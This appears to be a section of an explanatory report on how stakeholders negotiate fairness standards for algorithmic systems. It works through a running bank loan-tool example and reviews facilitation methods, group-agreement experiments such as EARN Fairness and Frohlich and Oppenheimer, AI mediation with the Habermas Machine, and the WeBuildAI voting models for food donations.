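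In the loan talks, the facilitator's draft might require a loan officer to review every flagged application within five working days. The officer would ask for evidence the tool lacks, such as recent payslips or the reason for a missed payment. Before clearing anyone, the officer would check that the applicant could afford the loan, which is the debt adviser's main concern. The bank would pay for the reviews and publish the results by age group.

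Whoever writes the draft has considerable power, since people usually amend what is on the page and forget what is missing. After many drafts, tired parties may accept terms they would have rejected at the start. Vague wording is also tempting because everyone can support it. The parties might all agree to "meaningful human review", for example, but the bank might then give its officers two minutes for each case.

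Next, the facilitator has to find out how much support the draft has. Kaner (2014), in *Striving for Unanimity*, describes a manager who asks whether everyone agrees, waits through a few seconds of silence and announces a decision without knowing what the silent people think. Even a spoken "yes" can mean that someone loves the proposal, has reservations about it, or dislikes it but wants to look like a team player. People are also often reluctant to say "no" because it would prolong the meeting.

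Kaner and his colleagues developed a scale in 1987 to replace yes and no. Its eight "gradients of agreement" run from whole-hearted endorsement to veto:

- whole-hearted endorsement
- agreement with a minor point of contention
- support with reservations
- abstention
- a need for more discussion
- dislike of the proposal but willingness to support it
- serious disagreement
- veto

The facilitator writes up the proposal, checks that everyone understands it, and asks each person where they stand on a scale of support. Kaner stresses that this is a poll, not a vote. If answers are scattered across the scale, the group may not have defined the problem well. If most people are in favour and a few object strongly, the person in charge can ask the objectors what would increase their support.

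Suppose the loan officers' representative says she needs more discussion. She explains that officers, like the tool's developers, hear about missed defaults but not about wrongful refusals, so an officer worried about their job would uphold nearly every flag. The parties respond by adding a clause that protects officers who follow the review procedure. In a yes-or-no vote, the parties might have missed this problem, and the review would then have cleared almost no flagged applicants.

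Kaner considers lukewarm support adequate for minor or short-lived decisions. He recommends seeking enthusiastic support when the stakes are high, the problem is hard, or people will have to use their own judgement to carry out the decision. All three conditions apply to the loan review. The officers' support may matter more than that of the bank's senior managers, who won't review applications themselves.

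How the facilitator takes the poll affects how honestly people answer. A show of hands lets junior staff see what their manager thinks before they answer. Kaner also suggests secret ballots, cards that everyone holds up at once, and two rounds of polling with a short discussion between them. A secret ballot protects best against false consensus, but with only three parties people can often guess who wrote what, so a private conversation may be safer.

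There is little evidence on how well the scale works. Kaner includes an account by the consultant Linda Colburn, who used it with a divided university faculty. She interviewed the members separately, had the group rewrite a statement of the main dispute, and polled them before and after a discussion. The second poll was nearly unanimous, and members volunteered for tasks. But this is a facilitator's report of her own success, in a book by one of the scale's inventors. The members also learned that they already agreed more than their positions suggested, and a bank and the applicants it rejects may not have such underlying agreement.

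### Recording dissent and setting a review date

Once the parties agree, the facilitator should record any remaining objections in the objectors' own words. People can then accept a deal without pretending to like it, and the next negotiators will know where to begin. ECNL and SocietyInside tell organisers to explain why they rejected any suggestion and to keep a public log of changes to the system. They cite research suggesting that people do not expect to get everything they ask for, but that explanations are crucial to their trust. The agreement should also name someone to answer the recorded objections, because recording them does little good if nobody has to respond.

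A review date addresses the parties' uncertainty about what will happen. The applicants' group can accept a remaining gap for a year more easily than for good. However, some borrowers will default only after the first year, so early results will make the cleared applicants look safer than they are. The parties also need to decide what happens if they cannot agree at the review. If the deal lapses, the bank can return to its old practice by stalling. It would have more reason to negotiate if the human reviews continued until the parties agreed on a replacement.

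### What the loan agreement changes

Under the draft, loan officers review 750 applications and clear 150 people whom the tool had wrongly flagged, 50 older and 100 younger. The bank still wrongly refuses 50 of the 800 older good payers and 100 of the 600 younger ones. The false-positive rate falls from 12.5% to 6.25% for the older group and from 33.3% to 16.7% for the younger group.

The gap halves, from 20.8 points to 10.4. This is just over the 10-point limit the parties settled on earlier, and the officers would have to clear three more of the younger good payers to meet it. But a younger good payer is still about 2.7 times as likely to be refused as an older one, because the review removes the same proportion of wrong flags from each group.

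Chouldechova's equation still applies because the review doesn't change the difference in base rates, though it raises the share of correct refusals from 60% to 75% in each group. To lower the younger group's false positive rate to 6.25%, officers would have to clear about 81% of its wrongly flagged members but only 50% of the older group's. Then 89% of refusals would be correct in the younger group, compared with 75% in the older group.

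The bank could make money on the deal. With £1,500 interest on each good loan, the 150 cleared applicants bring in £225,000. At £60 each, the reviews cost £45,000, which leaves £180,000. But officers will make mistakes, and each cleared applicant who defaults costs the bank £8,000. The bank still makes a profit as long as officers clear no more than 22 of the 450 people who would default, or about 5%.

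| Party | What it gains | What it pays | What it still disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 150 good borrowers, and it keeps the tool | £45,000 for reviews, and losses on any defaulters whom officers clear | Whether it must narrow the gap further |
| Applicants' group | 100 fewer wrongful refusals of younger people | It accepts unequal rates for a year, and 500 younger applicants wait for a review | The unchanged ratio, and whether the bank should score people at all |
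| Debt adviser | An affordability check before officers clear anyone | Some of her future clients may owe £8,000 that the tool would have stopped them borrowing | How many such debts are acceptable |

The delay is also unequal, since half of the younger applicants wait for a review, compared with a quarter of the older ones. Someone who needs a car for a new job could lose the job in those five days, even if the bank eventually approves the loan.

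The parties also disagree about how to check the result. The bank could lend to a random 40 of the 600 people it still refuses to learn how many of the 600 are good payers. About 30 of the 40 would default and 10 would repay. With £10,000 loans, the bank would lose around £225,000, as much as the cleared applicants bring in. Loans of £500 would cut the loss to about £11,000, but someone who can repay £500 cannot necessarily repay £10,000. The debt adviser might well object to lending to people the bank expects to default.

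All of this assumes that officers can recognise half of the tool's wrong flags. An officer who sees only the same data as the tool may just approve its recommendation. Leslie and colleagues warn that some people rely too heavily on an automated system and others distrust it so much that they ignore good advice. The bank could test its officers on old applications before the parties sign anything, although its records would show only how accepted borrowers behaved.

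### The Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness process

The loan talks start with an existing tool, whereas Curto and Comim designed their process, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF), to begin before a company has built anything. A multidisciplinary development team leads all nine stages, numbered 0 to 8.

| Stage | What the development team does | What stakeholders do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Decide whether to build | Assesses the setting and likely impact, then identifies stakeholders | Agree on fairness objectives and may conclude that nobody needs the system |
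| 1. Define needs | Documents users' needs and justifies how it ranks them | Explain their circumstances, beliefs and values |
| 2. Start the project | Recruits a diverse team and includes bias risks in the business plan | Reach agreements with the team as it learns about its own biases |
| 3. Frame the design | Studies real cases of exclusion | Join design sessions |
| 4. Prepare data and train | Looks for poor data, blind spots and features that stand in for sensitive ones | Receive something of value if they share data |
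| 5. Program the model | Adds methods to detect or reduce bias | No specific role |
| 6. Test | Tests each known risk separately and looks for new ones | Give feedback on prototypes |
| 7. Launch | Publishes measures of progress towards the agreed objectives | Help validate the launch |
| 8. Monitor | Repeats the process when it revises the system | Give further feedback and revisit the objectives |

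Stage 0 gives stakeholders the most power, because they can still stop the project. This addresses a common complaint about consultation, that organisations ask for people's views only after making the main decision. A company would also find this stage the hardest to accept. Curto and Comim do not say what happens if stakeholders disagree about whether to build the system, or how they could stop a company that went ahead against their wishes.

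The later stages give the team more control. It ranks users' needs, prepares the data and decides how to use the feedback. Much of this work looks like consultation, in which stakeholders give their views but someone else decides. The order is also awkward, since stakeholders agree on fairness objectives at stage 0 but the team documents users' needs in detail only at stage 1. A facilitator who wanted to understand the parties' interests before drafting terms would reverse these steps.

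Curto and Comim include some checks in their process. The team publishes the agreed objectives and regularly assesses progress. Participation counts as effective only if the system meets those objectives and the stakeholders judge that their participation went well. Curto and Comim also recommend that companies pilot the process on a project with clearly identified stakeholders before attempting anything more ambitious.

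The process was untested in 2023, and no published trial appears to have followed. An undated university record of Curto and Comim's paper shows only three citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. This suggests that few researchers have taken up the process, though a company could use it without publishing the results. Its individual steps are plausible, but there is no good evidence that the whole process produces fairer systems or lasting agreements.

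### Whether a party can be the facilitator

In the SAF process, the development team acts as facilitator, although it is also a stakeholder. At stage 0, it would chair a discussion about whether its own project should exist. A software company that sells loan tools, for example, would lose a contract if the answer were no.

The team could influence the result without lying, because it identifies the stakeholders, prepares the first impact assessment and helps people focus on a limited set of questions. It can also describe an option as technically impossible when it is merely expensive, and applicants may have no way to tell the difference. Curto and Comim recognise the danger of unequal power. They tell the team to discuss it before inviting anyone and to seek expert advice if necessary, but the team decides whether advice is necessary.

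It helps to keep developers closely involved because they know what the system can do and will have to carry out whatever the parties decide. In 2023 and 2024, ECNL tested an earlier version of its framework with Discord, a social media platform whose machine learning team was building models to detect abuse and harassment. Talking directly to engineers, and not only to the policy department, led to honest conversations about technical limits and gave ECNL a chance to influence the design.

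The parties can get these benefits by having an independent person run the talks while the developers answer questions as one of the parties. In many cases, ECNL and SocietyInside recommend facilitators from independent groups that participants trust. In the Discord pilot, ECNL brought in the outside participants and the company provided access to its staff. Discord still made the decisions, though it promised to use the feedback and report on changes to its products. ECNL was hardly neutral, since it campaigns for civic freedoms, and the favourable account of the pilot comes from ECNL itself.

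A facilitator's independence also depends on who pays her. If the bank hires her, she may want more work from it, even if she has no stake in the loan tool. The parties could give each side the right to veto her appointment and to dismiss her, and fix her fee in advance so that she earns the same whether or not they agree. A bonus for reaching an agreement would give her a reason to overlook false consensus.

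Even an independent facilitator has to decide what neutrality requires. The bank arrives with lawyers and data scientists, so it would keep its advantage over the applicants' group if she treated them equally, for example by giving each an hour and answering the same number of questions from both. ECNL and SocietyInside favour equity, which means giving people different levels of support so that they can achieve fair outcomes.

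Extra support for the weaker side also makes that side's agreement better evidence that the terms are fair. The bank might object that a facilitator who gives this support has become an advocate, and it may leave the negotiation. The facilitator could instead explain the evidence and help each side state its case, without advising anyone on what to accept. The applicants' group could get that advice from a separate expert whom the group chooses and the bank pays.

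The facilitator's role is harder to define when the parties agree at the expense of someone who is absent. Suppose the bank offers to fund the reviews by charging higher fees to new borrowers, none of whom are part of the negotiation. The facilitator would help the parties pass on the cost if she said nothing, but she would be deciding for them if she forbade the deal. She can ask who will pay, suggest that the parties hear from new borrowers, and resign if they refuse. These steps don't guarantee a fair result, but the parties could no longer claim that nobody had raised the question.

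### When insiders speak for the people affected

Many workshops on fairness include only people from the organisation that builds or uses the system. The Alan Turing Institute's workbook by Leslie and colleagues is meant to train civil servants, and its facilitators teach rather than mediate. In one exercise, each participant takes on the profile of a patient and moves forwards or backwards as the facilitator asks whether that patient would, for example, find digital health services easy to use or avoid care for fear of discrimination. In another, groups match examples of biased systems to types of data problem, and the facilitator corrects wrong answers.

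This is a reasonable way to teach people how data can mislead, but it would be a poor way to settle a conflict of values, where the facilitator has no answer sheet. The workbook also has an exercise on choosing a fairness metric, in which a team has 30 minutes to discuss a tool that helps doctors diagnose skin conditions. The tool works equally well across ethnic groups but is worse at detecting problems on darker skin, so the choice of groups matters as much as the choice of metric. Patients don't have to attend. In a real project, the team would explain its choice in a public Fairness Position Statement, which affected people could review only after the team had decided.

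*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on the recommendation system at Kiva, an American nonprofit that lets people lend small sums online to borrowers around the world. The system influences which borrowers lenders see. Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. They listed what would make the recommendations fair, chose the three most important factors and worked out how each would affect lenders, borrowers and local partner organisations. The facilitators also asked which considerations would be the biggest win for lenders but the greatest liability for borrowers, and vice versa, which made people consider the downsides of their own proposals.

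The discussions produced several ways to handle the conflicts. One employee compared the site to a farmers' market whose vendors swap stalls during the year so that everyone gets a turn in the best spot. Another objected to "playing God" by telling lenders which loans were fairest, and suggested letting them choose between Kiva's recommendations and their own search. A bank's negotiators could likewise set aside the question of which view is right and look for an arrangement that accommodates both.

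All three groups chose three indicators of fairness, but they found it harder to combine these into an overall judgement. Nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One employee proposed experimenting with some weights and adjusting them after seeing the results. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues do not regard complete agreement as the goal. They see the indicators as "boundary objects", which different groups can use together while each understands them from its own position. For example, a bank's risk manager could watch the false-positive rate for younger people as a sign of lost business, while an applicants' group could watch it as a sign of injustice.

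No borrowers or lenders took part. Kiva's employees spoke for the groups they worked with, partly because the researchers could not get lenders' details for privacy reasons and had difficulty reaching borrowers across many countries and languages. The most popular indicators included the number of lenders Kiva attracted. Several employees argued that this also helps borrowers, since more lenders can fund more loans. Borrowers whose loans rarely attract lenders might have chosen different indicators.

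The workshops show that colleagues can agree on what to monitor without agreeing on how much weight to give each item. These colleagues had an easier task than the parties to the loan dispute because they shared an employer and a mission, and none of them stood to lose a loan. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues asked groups of people without AI expertise to agree on metrics, and the participants had trouble resolving their conflicts.

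## Experiments in which groups had to agree on fairness

### Three teams and a credit-rating model

When Luo and colleagues ran the study in *EARN Fairness*, they knew of no earlier research on how stakeholders negotiate over fairness metrics. They recruited 18 people without AI expertise, most of them in their twenties, to judge a credit-rating model from the position of the people it rates. The model used 1,000 German credit records with 20 features each, and about 76% of its ratings were correct. Participants could check it for unequal treatment by age, gender and foreign-worker status.

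EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Each participant first had an hour-long individual session with an interactive tool that explained eight metrics, six for groups or subgroups and two for individuals. Participants could open the cases behind a figure, or change someone's credit rating and see how the metrics changed. They then ranked their top three metrics and set thresholds for groups, subgroups and individuals.

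| Metric | First choices |
|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 |
| Consistency | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 |
| Equalized odds | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |
| Predictive equality | 0 |
| Outcome test | 0 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people put counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first.

People who liked conditional statistical parity wanted the model to compare applicants with others who had similar jobs, savings or credit histories. One participant objected that age affects a person's job and credit history, so matching people on those features could hide unfairness to the young. Supporters of counterfactual fairness thought age and gender should make no difference. People who wanted to compare themselves with similar applicants liked consistency, but five participants doubted that anyone could measure similarity without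 bias.

The thresholds varied even more. The largest acceptable gap between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged 9.3. For subgroups, it ranged from 0 to 32 points and averaged 13, partly because some participants thought a comparison involving more features should be allowed a larger gap. On the individual metrics, where 100% is perfect, participants required between 70% and 100%. Only two of the 18 participants set the same three thresholds.

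The researchers then formed three teams of six, placing people with similar rankings in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. They told the teams that every member had to approve the result, and they stayed out of the discussions. One person did not attend, which left Team 3 with five members.

Team 1 began with majority votes. Its members put subgroups ahead of whole groups, dropped the three least popular metrics and compared their remaining favourites. They split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, and then began to discuss their reasons in depth. One man imagined two applicants with the same income and credit score, only one of whom gets a loan, because her group has a lower approval rate. Another member thought it would be selfish to look only at individuals and ignore equality between groups. They agreed to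 check the model for conditional statistical parity across subgroups, and to use counterfactual fairness to reconsider anyone who complained.

In Team 2, each person presented and defended their ranking, but nobody changed their mind. Someone proposed a vote on a joint top three, which failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The same person then suggested using conditional statistical parity first and an individual metric afterwards. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness as the second metric and one wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

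Two people dominated Team 3's debate. One argued for removing the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status before considering anything else. The other wanted to compare people with similar qualifications. The first speaker won, and the team ranked counterfactual fairness above conditional statistical parity, while the other teams ranked them the other way around. The team's sixth member, who was absent, had ranked conditional statistical parity first. If he had attended, the team would have been split three to three instead of three to two, and the debate might have ended differently.

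### Whether combining metrics settles the conflict

All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics, which let most people keep something they wanted. Team 1 also chose a sensible use for each metric, one for monitoring the model and one for handling complaints. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that group and individual metrics can conflict when developers try to satisfy both.

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the loan tool flags 10% of older applicants with clean repayment records and 30% of younger ones. Suppose the tool ignores age. The bank could satisfy conditional statistical parity for applicants with clean records by using a more lenient cut-off for those under 25, so that the tool flags 4 of the 40 younger applicants instead of 12. Eight younger applicants would then get loans that the bank would refuse them if they were older, which violates counterfactual fairness.

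Suppose that four of the eight older applicants the model still flags would have passed the younger group's cut-off. Under Team 1's agreement, these four could complain and win. The older group's rate would then fall to 5%, half the younger group's, creating a gap in the other direction. Team 3's order of priority would rule out the lenient cut-off, leaving the original gap in place. The teams had agreed which concern came first, but whoever ran the model would still have to decide what to do when the two concerns conflicted.

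The reported agreements also include no thresholds. In Team 2, one member would have accepted a gap of 30 points between subgroups, and another would have accepted no gap at all. Three members would have considered a gap of 8 points fair, and the other three would have considered it unfair. The team agreed on what to measure, but its members could still have disagreed about whether a given model passed.

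A bank would probably have objected to some of these agreements, because each extra metric can limit how the bank uses its predictions. Only one participant mentioned a trade-off between fairness and accuracy when explaining their thresholds. Nobody in the study stood to lose a loan or pay for a default, and everyone received a £20 voucher. Eight people found the tool mentally demanding, so some may have agreed to a combination of metrics partly to avoid further comparison. Three teams are too few to show whether voting or debate works better, but they show that people without technical training can discuss these metrics seriously and reach a joint position in about an hour.

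### Groups that chose how to divide income

In an older series of experiments, agreement directly affected people's pay. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, asked which principle of income distribution people would choose if they did not know how well off they would be. Rawls had argued that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Harsanyi expected them to maximise average satisfaction, which the experimenters represented as average income.

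The participants were students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland, usually in groups of five. They considered four principles, and in most versions they practised applying them to small sums of real money. They also had to pass a test on what the principles meant. One exercise used four possible distributions of household income, each with five income classes. The table shows which distribution each principle selects if the classes are the same size. The floor and range limit are illustrative.

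| Principle | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| Maximise the average, with a floor of $14,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| Maximise the average, with at most $15,000 between richest and poorest | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| Maximise the lowest income | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Compared with maximising the average, the floor gives the poorest household $2,000 more and lowers the average by only $400. Raising the lowest income by another $1,000 lowers the average by a further $3,000. Someone who cared about both the lowest income and the average could easily prefer the floor.

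Each group then discussed which principle to adopt and voted by secret ballot. If everyone agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the principle and assigned each member to an income class at random. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked any distribution at random. Members therefore had a reason to agree, but none of them knew which principle would pay them most.

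Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. All seven failures happened in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes and ended the experiment at the first impasse. Elsewhere, any member could ask for more discussion, and groups that reached an impasse could try again. This suggests that being able to return to a disagreement helps groups agree, but the comparison can't establish this because the Polish groups differed in other ways and the experimenters did not assign groups to the shorter procedure at random.

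About three-quarters of the 81 groups that chose a principle (a few of them by majority vote) wanted to maximise the average income with a floor. Ten chose to maximise the average alone, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. In their discussions, students worried about people going hungry but also about weakening the incentive to work. Many disliked a limit on the range of incomes because it would cap what they might earn.

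Unlike the teams in *EARN Fairness*, these groups usually had to agree on a number as well as a principle. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and about $19,700 in Warsaw. Groups that supported the same principle could still differ greatly on how much protection it should give.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think impartial choices of this kind can help show what is fair, but their participants were not completely impartial because they still knew who they were. A student who expects a good career has some reason to favor a minimum income with no cap on earnings. The experimenters had also put the popular compromise on the list, so the groups did not need to invent it. A bank and an applicants' group may have to invent their own, as the EARN teams did.

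### Choosing without knowing one's position

Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is the condition in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied it to an AI assistant. Across five online studies, they recruited 2,508 people to play or read about a game in which members of a group harvested trees for money. Some members had fields full of trees, and others had very few trees.

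Each participant chose a principle for the assistant to follow, either helping the players with the poorest fields or collecting as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the richest fields. The experiment varied whether participants learned which field they had before or after choosing.

In the second study, with 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high for people who did not know their field as for those who did. For example, if half of the informed participants had chosen that principle, 72% of the others would have. Three other studies found the same effect, with ratios from 2.2 to 9.3. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, where the researchers showed how much each player would get but labelled the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B". How a facilitator describes a fairness metric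 could therefore affect whether people treat the choice as a moral one.

The researchers also gave people a new field and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some participants who had first chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more under the other principle. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their original choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. But among people who had chosen the largest total harvest and would now gain by helping the worst-off, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil and 33% of those who had known their field kept their choice.

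Weidinger and colleagues attribute much of the effect to concern for fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained 51% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying the choice rather than describing what led to it.

These results seem inconsistent with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, whose groups almost never chose to do the most for the worst-off. The difference may be due to the options offered. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and they suggest testing a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Similarly, people choosing between leaving a loan tool as it is and making its error rates exactly equal may appear to disagree more than they would if they could also choose to limit the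 gap between those rates.

The participants also chose alone. The other members of their group were computer programs, so nobody had to persuade anyone. The studies show that people choose differently when they don't know their own interests, which could make agreement easier, but they do not test agreement itself. A bank will always know its own interests, but it can still agree on a metric before seeing the results.

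### Discussion compared with an algorithm

If people's preferences are known, an algorithm could work out a fair division without a meeting. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, examined how people react to such divisions. They used Spliddit, a website whose algorithms divide things such as rent or chores according to each person's stated preferences. Its method for chores is designed to give everyone a workload they would consider equal to the others'.

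In the first study, 55 people used the site to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for winning a game. On a seven-point scale, 30% rated their own result 4 or less for fairness, and 36% rated the whole group's result that low. Some wanted everyone to have the same number of items, even when the algorithm had satisfied their preferences. Others would have given up something for a person who needed it more, but the site could not account for that. People also entered false preferences, either to get what they wanted or to help someone else.

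In the second study, 103 people divided chores such as washing dishes, mopping a floor and sorting papers, and then did them. Lee and Baykal had 17 groups decide by discussion, with a ten-minute limit, and 16 use the Spliddit algorithm. People who had discussed the chores rated the fairness of their own share 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for those who had used the algorithm. The difference was larger when they rated the division for the whole group.

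People who tended to lead groups thought the division reached by discussion was much fairer for the group than the algorithm's, while those with little influence rated the two about the same. One participant described taking the lead, establishing her credibility and getting her pick of the chores. Another stayed quiet while the others chose, then washed the dishes because that was the chore left. Fourteen people assumed that because the others had accepted their chores, they found them fair.

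That assumption can hide a false consensus, and so can a high average rating. The same could happen in a discussion about lending, where the bank's managers might find the process fairer than the applicants do. A quarter of the people in the first study said the algorithm helped them avoid an awkward or negative exchange, so it might be useful for collecting views in private before a discussion, provided the group could change the rules the algorithm used to combine them.

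### AI systems as mediators

An AI system can also help people write a joint statement instead of dividing things for them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine. Like a mediator, it collects each person's views privately and then drafts a statement they might all accept. The experiments, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, concerned political questions such as whether to lower the voting age, rather than fairness metrics.

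Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and gives the group the leading drafts. The members rank them, criticise the winner in private and then rank a set of revised statements. A round takes about 15 minutes.

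The researchers compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups in which one randomly chosen member wrote the statements. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. This test had no round of criticism. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

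Tessler and colleagues also measured whether people moved closer to agreement. They subtracted the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a split of four to one scores 60 and a split of three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points after mediation. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, which means most were still divided.

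In another 75 groups, reading other people's opinions without a mediated statement made no difference to the score. An exploratory analysis suggested that people also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement. Working on a joint text may therefore matter more than whether an AI system writes it.

A mediator that aims for maximum approval could side with the majority. The researchers tested for this by comparing each statement's position with those of the members' opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average. The first statements gave their views a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after criticism. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so the minority lost support even though the statements gave its views at least proportional weight.

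The team then recruited 200 people, representative of the British population, for an online citizens' assembly that discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine could not check facts. If everyone had believed a false claim about default rates, the machine could have written a popular statement based on it.

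Later work has criticised and extended the idea. Volpe (2025), as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to deliberate for themselves. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas did not want discussion organised around producing consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that developers make choices about what deliberation is for when they select the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions. With Oleart, Palomo Hernández also argues that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political disputes.

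This criticism matters in practice because a machine designed to maximise approval may favour vague wording, as a human drafter might. Tessler and colleagues reply to worries about consensus by arguing that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) develops this idea, suggesting that a statement could record what a group agrees on and what it still disputes, in preparation for a vote or a negotiation. In the loan talks, a useful statement might record that everyone accepts the error counts but that the bank and the applicants disagree about a 10-point limit.

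A group can also produce several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that Fish and colleagues (2025) developed a way to select statements that represent people's opinions in proportion to how many hold them. If a third of the applicants rejected automated scoring altogether, their objection could have its own statement instead of being a clause in someone else's.

Another limit is that participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* addresses this by proposing AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would let many more applicants take part in some sense, but one party would again be imagining what another would accept. An applicant who never saw the argument would have no chance to change her mind or to object to how her representative put her case.

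### When groups reach agreement

Most groups that had to agree in these experiments did so, but nobody in them could do well by refusing. A failed discussion about income left every member with the same random draw, and a failed discussion about metrics would have had no consequences for the EARN teams. The bank in the loan talks, by contrast, can keep using its tool if there is no agreement. Babcock and Loewenstein's bargaining pairs, who had opposing interests, failed to agree far more often when they knew from the start which side they were on. This fits the veil-of-ignorance studies, in which people also chose differently once they knew what they stood to gain.

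More discussion helps if it leads to a new proposal. Team 2's members heard one another's reasons, but nobody changed their mind until someone suggested a combination, which the team then agreed on. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together, while the mediated groups converged as they worked on a shared statement. Both results support the facilitator's practice of giving the parties one draft to criticise, though neither study compared that practice with the alternatives used in real negotiations.

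Groups also agreed more easily when an option addressed more than one concern. A minimum income still allowed high earnings, and a combination of metrics covered both groups and individuals. People must still agree on a specific number for such options, such as the amount of the minimum income. The income groups showed that people can do this when they are equally uncertain about their own position. None of these studies required participants to agree on a fairness threshold with a lender who would pay for it.

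Researchers could test that case by randomly assigning people to act as lenders or applicants and asking both sides to agree on a metric and a threshold. They would pay lenders for profitable loans and applicants for approvals, and could then vary what the lender keeps if the talks fail. They could also ask each person privately whether they thought the agreement was fair, which would help show how many had accepted it only because they had no better choice.

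## Voting and weighting as alternatives to agreement

A group can reach a decision while its members still disagree. They can vote, or they can give each party's aims a weight and have a computer search for the system with the highest weighted score. Nobody has to change their mind about what is fair, as long as they accept the method. But someone has to choose the voting rule or the weights, and someone has to decide what people may vote on.

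### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe a voting system they designed with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has surplus food, the nonprofit's dispatchers pick an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers often picked whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more evenly could mean longer drives for volunteers, because many donors are in wealthier areas.

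The stakeholders who took part were the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The researchers used earlier interviews to select eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since a recipient's last donation. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. A program then estimated how much weight that person gave each factor.

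The resulting model of a person's judgement is a weighted sum. Suppose a volunteer's model adds 2 points for each percentage point of poverty and subtracts 1 for each minute of driving. A pantry scores 40 if it is 20 minutes away in an area with 30% poverty, and 15 if it is 5 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty.

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every session, 10 preferred the model learned from their choices and 5 preferred their own rules. The two could differ a lot. One staff member prioritised travel time in her choices but poorer areas in her written rules. She kept the model learned from her choices because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice.

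When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. If one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points, against 2 for A and 1 for C. The models sometimes mispredict what a person would choose, but Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors, meaning it is likely to give the same result as it would with people's true preferences.

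All but one of the participants thought the groups should have unequal voting power. On average they gave 46% of the vote to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3. A dispatcher sees the twelve options with the most points and makes the final choice.

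Lee and colleagues tested the system by rerunning 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
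| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models did better on every measure, so the feared trade-off between fairness and driving distance did not appear. But this was a simulation that included only some of the practical constraints dispatchers faced, and it doesn't show that the voting caused the improvement. Dispatchers tended to remember recipients they had used recently, and any program that searched the full list would have avoided this bias. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32. A better test of participation would compare the voting models with an algorithm the staff had designed alone.

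The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. Seeing one another's models sometimes corrected participants' mistakes about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers gave as much weight to need. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it, but she trusted the charity less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

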